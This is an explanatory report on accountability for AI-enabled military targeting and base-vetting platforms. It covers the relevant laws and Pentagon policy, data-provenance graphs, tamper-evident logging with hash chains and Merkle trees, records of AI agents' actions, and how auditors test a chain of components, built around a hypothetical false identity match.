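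The word "feasible" is harder to apply. Lawyers generally take it to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time. In the warehouse example, checking the image's real date was arguably not feasible for the commander, but it was for whoever accepted the interface months earlier. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, worry that a fast tempo will gradually lower the standard. If every headquarters approves targets within seconds, a commander who does the same may look reasonable. Their point is persuasive because the armed force chooses the tempo. An army that buys software to decide faster should not be able to use lack of time as an excuse for failing to check.

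Command responsibility, the doctrine that the simple military rule resembles, is also narrow because it requires a crime by a subordinate. In the form used by the International Criminal Court, a commander is guilty if forces under his effective control committed a crime, he knew or should have known about it, and he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, though some tribunals have accepted recklessness. An analyst who honestly believed the trucks were there has probably not committed a war crime, and the software cannot commit one. The doctrine may therefore not apply when several people make honest mistakes based on one another's work, which an integrated platform makes more likely.

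Woodcock and Dorsey argue that if commanders knew, or should have known, that their target data was unreliable, continuing to rely on it looks like recklessness rather than an accident. They apply this argument to the strike on the school in Minab. Analysts had reportedly warned for years that the database was out of date. But a warning to one office does not prove that a commander in another knew of it, and Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI makes it harder to trace what information was available and who ignored it.

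International law also holds the state responsible for what its armed forces do. A claim against the state doesn't have to single out one person, because the analyst, the database office and the commander all act for the same state. But lawyers disagree about whether to combine what separate offices knew when judging whether the state took enough care. Victims also have few places to bring a claim. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s.

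### Whether Directive 3000.09 covers decision support

Some rules apply before anyone uses a system. Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review whether a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", would be unlawful. The Pentagon reviews the legality of weapons under its own policies. Legal scholars disagree about whether targeting software is a means or method of warfare. A review before purchase would cover vision models that the integrator may replace within 90 days.

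The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the latest revision to January 2023. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. The 2023 text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), therefore seems to remain in force.

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It therefore does not cover a decision-support system that finds and ranks targets on a screen and leaves a person to pass the order to a separate weapon.

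The boundary is less clear when the software connects directly to a weapon. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that find possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank them by priority, and Maven does all three. The Pentagon's general dictionary defines a weapon system as weapons together with the related equipment they need. Under that definition, software that sends a target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, as Palantir representatives have described, could be part of a semi-autonomous weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how AI that plans operations or advises commanders would be classified.

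Even if Maven did qualify, the consequences would be modest. Semi-autonomous systems are exempt from the directive's strictest procedure, a senior review in which three top officials must approve a weapon before development and three must approve it again before fielding. They would still have to pass realistic testing, and their technologies and data sources would have to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The last requirement would help in tracing an out-of-date record, but "relevant personnel" probably means the department's own people, not a court or a victim's lawyer.

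The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, apply to all its AI, including decision support. Under the "traceable" principle, methods, data sources and documentation should be auditable, but the principle does not specify which events to log or how long to keep the logs.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap, and it matches how the software now works, but it could also overload the directive's approval process. An autonomous weapon needs new approval when changes to its algorithms take it outside what officials approved before, and a platform with dozens of models might change that much several times a year. Officials would then have to approve new versions in a hurry or leave soldiers using old ones.

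Governments also describe the human's role in different terms. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, compares the American requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "clear human responsibility". According to Just Security, the United States said in 2016 that it had deliberately left its phrase vague because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. That reason is fair, but none of these phrases specifies what information the human must have.

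### What the law requires systems to record

Under both Article 22 and the duty of feasible precautions, a court has to ask what people relied on and what they could have checked, and it needs records to find out. Article 25 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires police systems to log when someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must make it possible to establish the reason, the date and time and, as far as possible, who did it. A data protection authority can demand the logs.

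The list includes combining records, so a police platform would have to log a merge like the electrician's. But it would have to record a reason only for consulting or disclosing records. An investigator might learn that an officer opened the file at 10:40 for a vetting check and that the platform had merged two records the night before, but not why the model matched them. Governments could delay full compliance for older systems until May 2023, and in exceptional cases until May 2026. Britain kept a similar rule after leaving the EU but in 2025 dropped the requirement to log a reason, the entry an auditor would most want to compare with an officer's actual work.

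Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The Act sets detailed minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that find a face in a crowd. These logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Suppliers and users must generally keep their logs for at least six months. Article 12 does not require the logs of separate systems to be compatible, so a matching model and a risk model from different companies could both comply even if an investigator struggled to connect their entries.

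These duties are not yet in force. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company operates it. If soldiers and police share a system, the Act covers its police use, so a shared platform could need full logs for the police and none for the soldiers.

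The US Congress sets many of the Pentagon's duties in the yearly defence authorisation act. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and the 2025 act requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A provision written for the 2026 act, as summarised in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the department to report any waiver of the directive to Congress within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration. All three provisions concern the department's policies or types of weapon, and none requires anyone to record how an analyst selected a particular target. Because they follow the directive's definitions, they probably also exclude decision support.

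The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the 2027 act, which it finished in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require military AI and autonomous weapons to "maintain records of target selection data and logic". It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses may be the most useful part, because they would show how often officers catch a mistake in time. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that the systems work as expected, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The final act may differ from the draft, and its effect on Maven would depend on which systems Congress chose to cover.

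### Learning of the decision and getting it reviewed

A person who is harmed can use these records only if he knows there is something to look for. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decision-making and give them meaningful information about its logic, but only when there is a decision in the sense of Article 22. If the match or the score does not count as a decision in law, the electrician has no right to an explanation of its logic, so he may not realise that a match took place.

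The US Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to keep the records they use to make decisions about people accurate and complete enough for those decisions to be fair. Citizens and permanent residents can ask to see their records and have them corrected. Congress added a rule about false matches in 1988. When an agency uses computer matching to check eligibility for federal benefits, it must generally verify a result independently, notify the person and give them time, usually 30 days, to contest it before cutting the benefit.

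That rule would have helped the electrician greatly, but it does not cover him because being refused entry to a base is not a loss of benefits. Agencies may also exempt classified and investigative records from the rights of access and correction. If he sued for damages, he would have to prove that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully, and under a 2012 Supreme Court ruling he could recover only financial losses. An agency that simply forgot to update a record would be unlikely to meet the test of intentional or wilful conduct. A foreigner harmed by an air strike has no rights under the Act.

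The Supreme Court decided a similar case, *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy*, in 1961. A naval base had withdrawn the entry badge of Rachel Brawner, a contractor's cook, on unspecified security grounds. The court ruled five to four that the Constitution did not entitle her to a hearing or to be told the specific reasons. No software was involved, and the officials presumably knew why they had acted. Officials using a modern platform could withhold the reasons for a decision and also be unable to reconstruct them.

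Secrecy also keeps people from reaching a court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law but could not show that the government would intercept their communications, because the surveillance was secret. The Supreme Court dismissed the case for that reason. The German Constitutional Court, by contrast, heard complaints against the police data laws without requiring the complainants to prove that officers had analysed their records. People rarely learn that a platform has processed their data, so this is probably the most important procedural difference between the two systems for anyone affected.

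Victims of a strike usually know that it happened, but they face other obstacles. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the government linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners sued, arguing that the intelligence was wrong. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to decide whether the strike had been a mistake, holding that this was a political question outside the courts' role. A complete log would not have helped the owners unless a court was willing to consider it. The government can also withhold evidence as a state secret, and the law that lets people sue it for negligence excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime.

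Outsiders know little even about the Pentagon's internal reviews. Officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). An earlier Pentagon statement had indicated that no weapon had needed one. Breaking Defense noted that this could mean either that no programme had met the criteria or that officials had waived the review, which the deputy secretary may do "in cases of urgent military need". NSPM-11, which has a classified annex, makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for respecting the law. But it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so in Bovens's terms it names the actors without giving the people affected a forum.

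European police platforms will also be partly hidden from the public. The AI Act requires public bodies to register many high-risk systems in an EU database, but entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that regulators can read and the public cannot. A citizen who suspects a false match therefore has to rely on a regulator to check the entry.

### The case for exemptions and the case for closing them

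The argument from operational security is serious. An enemy who obtained a log of what a headquarters searched for, and when, would learn which places it was watching and how soon it might act. Publishing the rules for ranking targets would help opponents disguise themselves. Even confirming that a platform uses a particular sensor could lead to deaths, since the enemy might learn to avoid it. Courts are also poorly placed to judge a commander's choices in battle, and officers who expect a lawsuit over every strike may avoid lawful and necessary ones.

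These reasons justify restricting who can read a log, but not going without one. Armed forces already store the underlying intelligence in classified systems, and they could protect the record of how an analyst used it in the same way. Directive 3000.09 requires auditable data sources for weapon systems, so the Pentagon accepts that records are compatible with secrecy for weapons. The Senate committee that wanted records of target selection also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, which suggests that even strong supporters of the technology do not see record-keeping as a threat to it.

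Reviewers with security clearance could read what the public cannot. In the United States, an inspector general or a congressional committee can do this. British courts can hear secret evidence in closed session, where a cleared lawyer represents the interests of the excluded party. That lawyer cannot freely discuss the evidence with the client, who may never learn why they lost. This procedure is a poor substitute for an open hearing, but it offers more protection than Brawner had.

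Speed justifies some exemptions better than others. Directive 3000.09 exempts certain defensive weapons from the senior review, such as those that protect a base or ship against a mass of incoming missiles, when a person may have only seconds to respond. In much of Maven's work, though, planners can check a list of fixed buildings long before a war starts. But Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported on a Washington hearing that September where critics raised concerns that the software leaves people too little time to check.

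Exempting decision-support systems from record-keeping is much harder to defend than exempting them from senior review, because software can write a log entry without slowing the officer down. Approval by three senior officials takes much longer, and requiring it for every new version of a vision model would probably do more harm than good. Extending the directive's requirement of auditable data sources to any software that proposes or ranks targets would close most of the gap with a modest burden, without anyone having to decide whether Maven is a weapon.

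## How logs and data lineage record what a platform did

Before software can log anything, someone has to decide what each entry will contain. For US government systems, that decision usually starts from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that civilian agencies must follow and the Pentagon has also adopted. Its logging controls serve mainly to catch intruders and staff who misuse their access. An investigator who wants to know why an electrician could not enter a military base needs a fuller record.

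### What an ordinary audit log contains

NIST asks for six things in every log entry: the type of event, when it happened, where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people, programs or files involved. When the officer at the gate opens the electrician's file, the platform might cover all six by recording that user 0417 viewed file 88213 at 10:40:12 from workstation 12 through the vetting application, and that the request succeeded. That entry would help to catch an officer who was looking up her neighbours, but it contains nothing about the merge, the risk score or the summary.

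Much of the catalogue consists of blanks for each organisation to fill in, including which events to log and how often somebody must read the logs. NIST accepts that an organisation may turn off a system's ability to log every file access, because constant logging can slow the system down. But the organisation must write down why the events it chose are adequate for investigating an incident afterwards. An auditor could sensibly begin with that document. If the base logs only logins and file views, the document must explain why those are enough.

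Clocks need more care on a platform than in a single database. NIST requires each log entry to use Coordinated Universal Time or a known offset from it, and lets the organisation decide how precise the time must be. If the clock on the server that merges records runs three minutes fast, a merge at 10:39 is logged as 10:42. An officer who opened the file at 10:40 would then appear to have seen it before the merge.

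Organisations must also protect their logs from unauthorised changes. The stricter options include writing them to discs that nobody can overwrite and keeping them on a separate machine. Another control calls for "irrefutable evidence" that a person performed a given action, and FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, a version of these controls for cloud services used by the government, extends this requirement to approvals. Such evidence would make it hard for the officer to deny that she approved the refusal, though nobody in this case doubts that she did. When storage fills up, an organisation may overwrite the oldest entries, stop logging or shut the system down. A headquarters at war will not shut down its targeting system to save the log, so it will probably lose entries.

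NIST updated the catalogue in August 2025, adding, among other things, a control on the format in which software records security events. It is preparing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI. In a draft outline for predictive models, NIST (2026) proposes to include event logging, log review, provenance and traceability. The outline's two examples are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, and neither describes a chain of models that pass results to one another. Overlays for AI agents are still proposals on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (an executive order of September 2026 told agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence"). In January, NIST planned to finish the series in 2027.

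### Provenance as a graph

A log is a list of events. To show how one result fed into the next, engineers usually draw provenance as a graph. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, provides a widely used vocabulary for these graphs. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a record. An activity, such as a matching run, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent, which can be a person, an organisation or a running program, bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. The relations between them have past-tense names because they describe what happened, which may differ from what the system's designers intended.

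In simplified notation, the refusal at the gate looks like this:

```
wasDerivedFrom(imported_record, agency_record)
used(matching_run, imported_record)
used(matching_run, contractor_file)
wasGeneratedBy(merged_file, matching_run)
used(scoring_run, merged_file)
wasGeneratedBy(risk_score, scoring_run)
used(summarising_run, merged_file)
wasGeneratedBy(summary, summarising_run)
used(review, summary)
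wasGeneratedBy(refusal, review)
wasAssociatedWith(review, officer)
```

An investigator starts with the officer's review and follows the lineage graph backwards. The review used the summary, the summarising run used the merged file, the matching run used the imported record, and that record came from the agency. If the agency corrects its record, the platform can also follow the links forwards to every merged file, score and refusal that depended on the old version, including refusals of people who never complained.

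Because an entity has "fixed aspects," the agency's record before a correction and the record after it are two entities. In W3C's example, a car in Boston and the same car after someone drives it to Cambridge can count as two entities, with the drive as the activity between them. Many databases overwrite the old version of a record. The link in the graph would then lead the investigator to a record that shows a dropped charge, which would not explain why anyone turned the man away.

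The relation "was derived from" needs the most caution. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used that paint while producing the picture, but the picture does not derive from it. The same doubt arises with every file that a risk model scores. The graph can show that the model received the weapons charge along with two hundred other fields, but not that the charge raised the score. W3C leaves it to whoever keeps the record to determine by other means whether an input influenced the result, for example by scoring the file again without the charge and comparing the scores.

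*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record the work of AI agents, identifies another limit of PROV, which can show that a summary came from a document but cannot directly express whether the document supports or contradicts it. For the electrician, a "contradicts" link between the court's dismissal and the agency's record would have been the most valuable link in the graph, assuming the platform held court data. Creating such a link requires reading both documents, and a language model can make mistakes when it does this.

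### From data lineage to decisions

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) applied these methods to accountability in *Decision Provenance*. They want records of the whole "decision pipeline", meaning everything that fed into a decision, the decision itself and whatever followed from it, across all the systems and organisations involved. They observe that people usually can't see what happens to data once it moves to another software component or organisation. A faulty sensor can cause disruption much later and several systems away, with nothing to connect the two.

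Their most practical suggestion is to use the records before anything goes wrong. A system that reads the provenance of incoming data can reject items that are past their expiry date or from an unreliable source. If the base had had a rule to hold back undated criminal charges, the weapons charge would have gone to a clerk for checking instead of straight into the electrician's file. Singh and colleagues present decision provenance as a concept for others to develop, and there is still little evidence from working systems. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that existing research describes what should be traceable but does not map where traceability fails in the recommender system of a very large online platform.

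A reviewer also needs to know what people did with the data. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, took their approach from English administrative law, under which a court generally examines how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. The official must consider all the relevant information, ignore the irrelevant, and rely on accurate facts. A judge could apply these tests without understanding how the matching model works, and the outdated charge would count against the refusal.

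Cobbe, Lee and Singh divide the life of an automated system into twelve steps, from procurement to the disclosure of records, and discuss what to keep at each. They advise organisations to record what information users saw and how the system presented it. They also recommend recording what actually happened, because daily practice often differs from the manual.

Procurement records can matter as much as records of daily use. In the warehouse example, where the commander approved a strike because the screen showed an old image with today's date, the operational log traces the strike to him. Only the procurement file would show who accepted the interface and whether anyone tested its dates. Cobbe, Lee and Singh warn that incomplete records can mislead people in this way about where a problem lies.

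In *Outlining Traceability*, Kroll (2021) argues that records should show how a system worked, how people built it and for what purpose. Suppose a supplier built a risk model to help a military base choose which visitors to search, and the base later used it to choose which visitors to turn away. Every log entry would look normal, and only a record of the original purpose would reveal the change.

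Even a complete trail does not show that anyone acted well. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) makes this argument about software development, where reference numbers can connect related pieces of work without showing whether any of it was justified. If the officer enters "weapons charge" as her reason, an investigator can trace it to the agency, but it is still a bad reason, and someone outside the system has to make that judgement.

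### The full record of the refusal

Put together, these proposals would give the electrician's case a record like the one below, with invented entries.

| What the record holds | Entry for the electrician | In an ordinary access log? |
|---|---|---|
| Source data: identifier, version, date of the agency's last change | Record 4471, version 3, 14 March 2023 | No |
| Import: time, any fields lost | 02:10; lost the date of the charge | Time only |
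| Match: fields compared, score, threshold, model version | Same name and birth year, different address; 0.86 against a threshold of 0.85; version 3.2 | No |
| Risk: version of the file, score, rank, model version | Merged file, version 1; 0.91; fourth of sixty; version 1.7 | No |
| Summary: model version and settings, all prompts, retrieved documents, output | Four sentences, with the merged file and the prompts behind them | No |
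| Screen: text on display, and what was one click away | Summary and risk score; no notice of the merge | No |
| Officer: identity, times of opening and closing, links followed | User 0417; 10:40:12 to 10:41:27; none | Identity and opening time |
| Decision: outcome, reason | Refused; "weapons charge" | Outcome, sometimes |

The match row would probably help an investigator most, because it shows that the score exceeded the 0.85 threshold by 0.01 although the addresses differed. The investigator would then look in the procurement file for who chose that threshold and on what evidence.

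The screen row matters for judging how much blame the officer deserves, which depends partly on whether one click would have revealed the merge. Nobody can reliably reconstruct what she saw from the data alone, because the display depends on the version of the interface and, in a platform like Maven, on the user's role and clearance. The platform therefore has to store the text she saw or an image of the screen.

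The officer had the file open for 75 seconds, so she studied it for at most that long, and she may have spent most of that time on the phone. The stated reason is also weak evidence if the platform fills it in from the summary and she only has to accept it, because the log will then contain the language model's wording under her name. Typing a reason herself might take ten seconds per file, or ten minutes in a morning of sixty files, which seems worthwhile for knowing what she thought.

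Several systems with different owners would produce these eight rows. Linking them requires each component to receive a case number with the data and pass it on with its result. Without that number, an investigator would have to match the rows by name and time, the sort of guesswork that caused the false match.

### Making a log hard to falsify

A record this detailed could embarrass several of the organisations that keep it. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems in fields such as commerce and finance. Eighty-seven said their organisation logged information automatically, and 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people changing records in bulk to meet their targets, then changing them back after the audit. The survey is weak evidence of how often this happens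 in government, but officials have similar motives.

Cryptography can expose this kind of tampering. The basic tool is a hash function, written H, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. In the common SHA-256 version, the fingerprint is 32 bytes long. Changing a single letter of the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and finding two pieces of data with the same one should be practically impossible. In a hash chain, the hash of each log entry eᵢ also covers the hash before it:

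hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

The two bars mean that the software joins the two items end to end before hashing them. If entry 500 records the merge and somebody deletes the match score from it, the entry no longer matches its stored hash. If that person recomputes the hash, the hash for entry 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

An administrator with enough access could rewrite the log and recompute the whole hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what AI agents may do, acknowledges that an auditor can detect this only by comparing the chain with a hash stored elsewhere. The base could send the latest hash to an inspector general every evening without revealing the log's contents. If anyone later changed that day's entries, the recomputed hash would not match the inspector general's copy.

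Checking a chain means working through all of it, but a Merkle tree allows much shorter proofs. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root. A million entries take 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. To prove that the refusal is in the log, the base hands over that entry and 20 other hashes, one from each level below the root. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result equals the root in the inspector general's files. The 20 hashes total 640 bytes, and the auditor learns nothing about the contents of the other entries, which is useful when most of them are classified.

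These techniques are well established. *Right to History* (2026) notes that public logs built on Merkle trees already protect billions of website certificates, and cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

Tamper-evident logging also takes little computing power. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that a single processor core recorded about 44,600 hash-chained events a second, or nearly four billion a day, although this took 93 times as much computation as adding entries to a plain list. A design based on Merkle trees, in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), handled more than 130,000 entries a second with less than 5 megabytes of memory.

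If the hashes agree, nobody has altered or removed an entry since the inspector general received the root. Matching hashes do not show that the entries were true when the software wrote them. The chain would preserve the false match between the electrician and the other man like any other entry. Matching hashes also do not show that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which describes a logging design for AI agents, says the design cannot guarantee that every event reaches the recorder, or that new entries are true once an attacker controls the machine. Comparing the logs on both sides of a connection helps a little. If the agency's log shows 212 records sent overnight and the platform's shows 209 received, three are missing.

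### Language models and agents

With conventional software, an investigator can often rerun a step and get the same result from the same input, but this may fail with a language model. The model usually generates each word partly at random, and even with the randomness turned off, small differences in how the hardware orders its arithmetic can change a word and everything after it. Suppliers also update the models they host and withdraw old ones. Palantir had replaced Claude in Maven by October 2026, so someone investigating a summary from March 2026 might be unable to rerun the model that produced it.

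The log therefore has to contain the summary, the documents that the model retrieved and the exact prompts, including any standing instructions from suppliers that the base may have no right to see. If the model is available, fifty runs on the stored input would still show whether it leaves out the merge nearly every time or did so once by chance. Asking the model why it left out the merge would not establish the cause, because its explanation is also generated text and may not reflect what produced the summary.

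It can also be hard to tell who acted. Platforms commonly connect to source systems through a service account, a login that belongs to a program and serves many users. The agency's log would show that the base's platform read the record of the electrician's namesake, but not whether the request came from a nightly import, an officer or an AI agent. NIST suggests recording the individuals behind a group account, but only as optional extra information. PROV has an "acted on behalf of" relation, under which whoever delegates a task keeps some responsibility for it, and *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the standard to the interactions of AI agents.

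Agents are models that carry out tasks by calling other programs, and they can delegate as well. An officer might ask one agent to prepare the day's files, and that agent might ask a second to check addresses in six databases. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their recorder for chains like this. Each entry has eight parts:

- the action that the agent proposed
- the rules that applied to it and the verdict under each
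- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the data that the agent had consulted
- the versions of the software
- who delegated the task, and with what authority

The approval part includes the request the approver saw, much like the screen row in the gate record, but the design has no field for how long the approver looked at it or why they agreed. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning, partly because its form varies between suppliers and some contracts may forbid logging it.

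In tests, mostly on artificial workloads, the recorder typically added 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to each event. Entries with fixed fields were also much easier to search. In a search for events involving a safety rule, a structured query returned only relevant entries, while about one in 77 results from an ordinary text search was relevant.

The recorder can also post its hashes to a public blockchain, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend this only for organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party to hold the hashes, and consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A defence ministry would have a further reason to avoid the blockchain, because the recorder in the tested setup posted one hash for every hundred events, and an enemy could use the rate of posts to tell how busy a headquarters was. Posting at fixed times would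 hide this.

No log format has become standard. Bindschaedler and colleagues mention a draft for a hash-chained log of agents' actions at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, but note that it has no Merkle trees and no evaluation. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that standards and regulation are converging on traceability and record-keeping. It is harder to agree on which fields the records should contain, and a platform with 20 suppliers needs them all to use the same fields.

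### Where the record stops

Even a well-designed log can record only what its keeper can see. The supplier may run the matching model on its own servers and return only a score. The base can log that score, but not the model's version or the fields it compared unless the supplier provides them. *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit, prompts buyers to consider access to data pipelines and access for auditing models when they write their requirements. It also prompts them to check whether they have budgeted to keep a traceability matrix up to date. A checklist does not bind the supplier, so the buyer has to put its answers to these questions into the contract.

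Classification can also cut the record short. Analysts on a highly classified network might mark a building as an enemy command post because of an intercepted call, and pass only the mark to the platform that planners use. Removing the source protects the people and methods behind it, but the planners' provenance graph then begins with the mark. The more secret network could attach a reference number and a hash of the full record to the mark. These would tell planners nothing about the source, but an investigator with clearance for both networks could use them to find the original record and check that nobody had changed it.

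Storage is a smaller problem for text than for images. If each of Maven's 100,000 or so users generated 1,000 events a day, an extra 512 bytes per event would add about 51 gigabytes a day, or 19 terabytes a year, which fits on a single large hard drive. The prompts and documents would need more space, and drone video far more. A log can identify a video by its hash and leave the file in the video archive, but the archive must then keep every video that anyone relied on, possibly for years, because inquiries into air strikes often start late. Cobbe, Lee and Singh also advise against recording everything, because reviewers may struggle to find what matters in so much material.

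Detailed logs change how people work, sometimes for the worse. Chappidi and colleagues mention office workers who badge in briefly and then leave because their employer tracks attendance by badge. Similarly, an officer who knows that the platform times her reviews could open a file, leave her desk and approve the refusal when she returns, and the logged time would look like a thorough review.

More detailed logs are more attractive to thieves and spies. The base's log contains a copy of a false allegation about the electrician, which stays there after the agency corrects its own record. Cobbe, Lee and Singh recommend encryption, strict limits on access and a second log of everyone who reads the first. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor can receive three events out of a thousand without being able to read the rest.

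*aiAuthZ* deletes the encrypted contents of old entries after a set period but keeps their hashes, so the chain still passes its checks. Deletion would remove the allegation against the electrician, but the base could then prove only that it had refused him, and nobody could find out why. The contents should therefore last at least until his deadline to complain has passed.

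## How auditors test a chain of components and name who answers for it

With a complete record of the electrician's refusal, an investigator could learn what happened to him, but not how often the base makes this mistake or whose job it is to stop it. Auditors can find out how often it happens by testing many cases against a standard. Managers have to decide whose job it is beforehand, because after a mistake everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

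### Four kinds of audit

A component audit tests one model on cases with known answers and measures how often it is right. An interface audit compares the data one system sent with the data the next one received. A process audit checks whether people followed the rules, such as a requirement to review a file before refusing someone entry. An outcome audit checks final results against outside sources, for example by asking a court whether a person refused entry over a weapons charge really faced one.

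Government auditors have long tested interfaces and processes, because agencies' accounts depend on both. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, gives auditors three tests for data in its *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026). Data is complete if the system recorded every event it should have, accurate if it recorded each one properly and on time, and valid if the recorded events happened and staff followed the prescribed procedures.

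The Department of Defense's *FIAR 301*, a training course for the Pentagon's financial audits, teaches that auditors must be able to follow a transaction from its start to the final report and back again. Each direction catches different errors. An auditor who works back from fifty refusals can find charges that belonged to someone else. Working forward from fifty court dismissals can reveal any that never reached the base, which an auditor would miss by checking only the records that arrived.

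### How the gate passes every audit but one

Suppose the base vets 10,000 visitors in a year, and 40 of them have an open weapons charge. The matching model finds all 40 but also attaches someone else's charge to 40 of the other 9,960 visitors, and the officer refuses all 80.

| Audit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Component: matching model | Compare matches with known identities | Right for 99.6 per cent of visitors; the contract requires 99. Pass |
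| Component: risk model | Check that files with a weapons charge score high | All 80 do. Pass |
| Component: summariser | Look for false statements about the file | None. Pass |
| Interface | Compare the agreed fields on both sides | All arrived intact. Pass |
| Process | Look for an officer's review before each refusal | 80 out of 80. Pass |
| Outcome | Check each refusal against court and identity records | 40 out of 80 wrong. Fail |

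The matching model looks good because its score covers all 10,000 visitors, and most of them have no similar record that could be mistaken for theirs. The outcome auditor's 50 per cent error rate covers only refusals. An auditor who checked the results for all visitors would report an error rate of 0.4 per cent for the same year at the same gate. Both figures are correct, but an electrician who has just lost a week's work would care about the error rate among refusals.

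The interface passes because of how the base wrote its specification. The accounting firm Moss Adams (2023) notes that transfers use computing resources, so a user may tell the developer to include only certain fields. If the base left out the date of the charge to save resources, the date is not an agreed field, and the transfer counts as complete without it. GAO's manual also includes a check that systems sharing reference data hold consistent versions of it. That check would not help the electrician either, because the agency and the base both show his namesake's charge as open. An auditor would have to consult the court, which is outside both organizations.

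A better process audit could have failed the gate, because GAO tells auditors to assess a control's design as well as whether it exists and works consistently. The officer carried out her review every time, but the summary she saw never mentioned a merge, so she could not have caught a false match however careful she was. An auditor might have noticed this after ten minutes at her screen, without checking any refusals.

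Process audits also assume that an agency has enough reviewers. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said cuts have made it untenable to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If the official is right, agencies may soon fail these audits, or pass them with reviews that last a few seconds.

### How many cases are enough

An auditor can check 80 refusals one by one. A larger platform needs sampling, and the arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose an auditor checks 300 random cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample of n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives a clean sample 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

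(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 cases this gives 1 per cent. The auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no higher than that, but cannot call it zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder aimed at surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, who worried that doctors would take a run of operations without a disaster as proof of safety.

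The same equation gives the sample size needed to catch a rare fault. To have a 95 per cent chance of encountering an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases, the auditor needs to sample 2,995 cases. With a sample of 300, the auditor would miss it nearly three times out of four.

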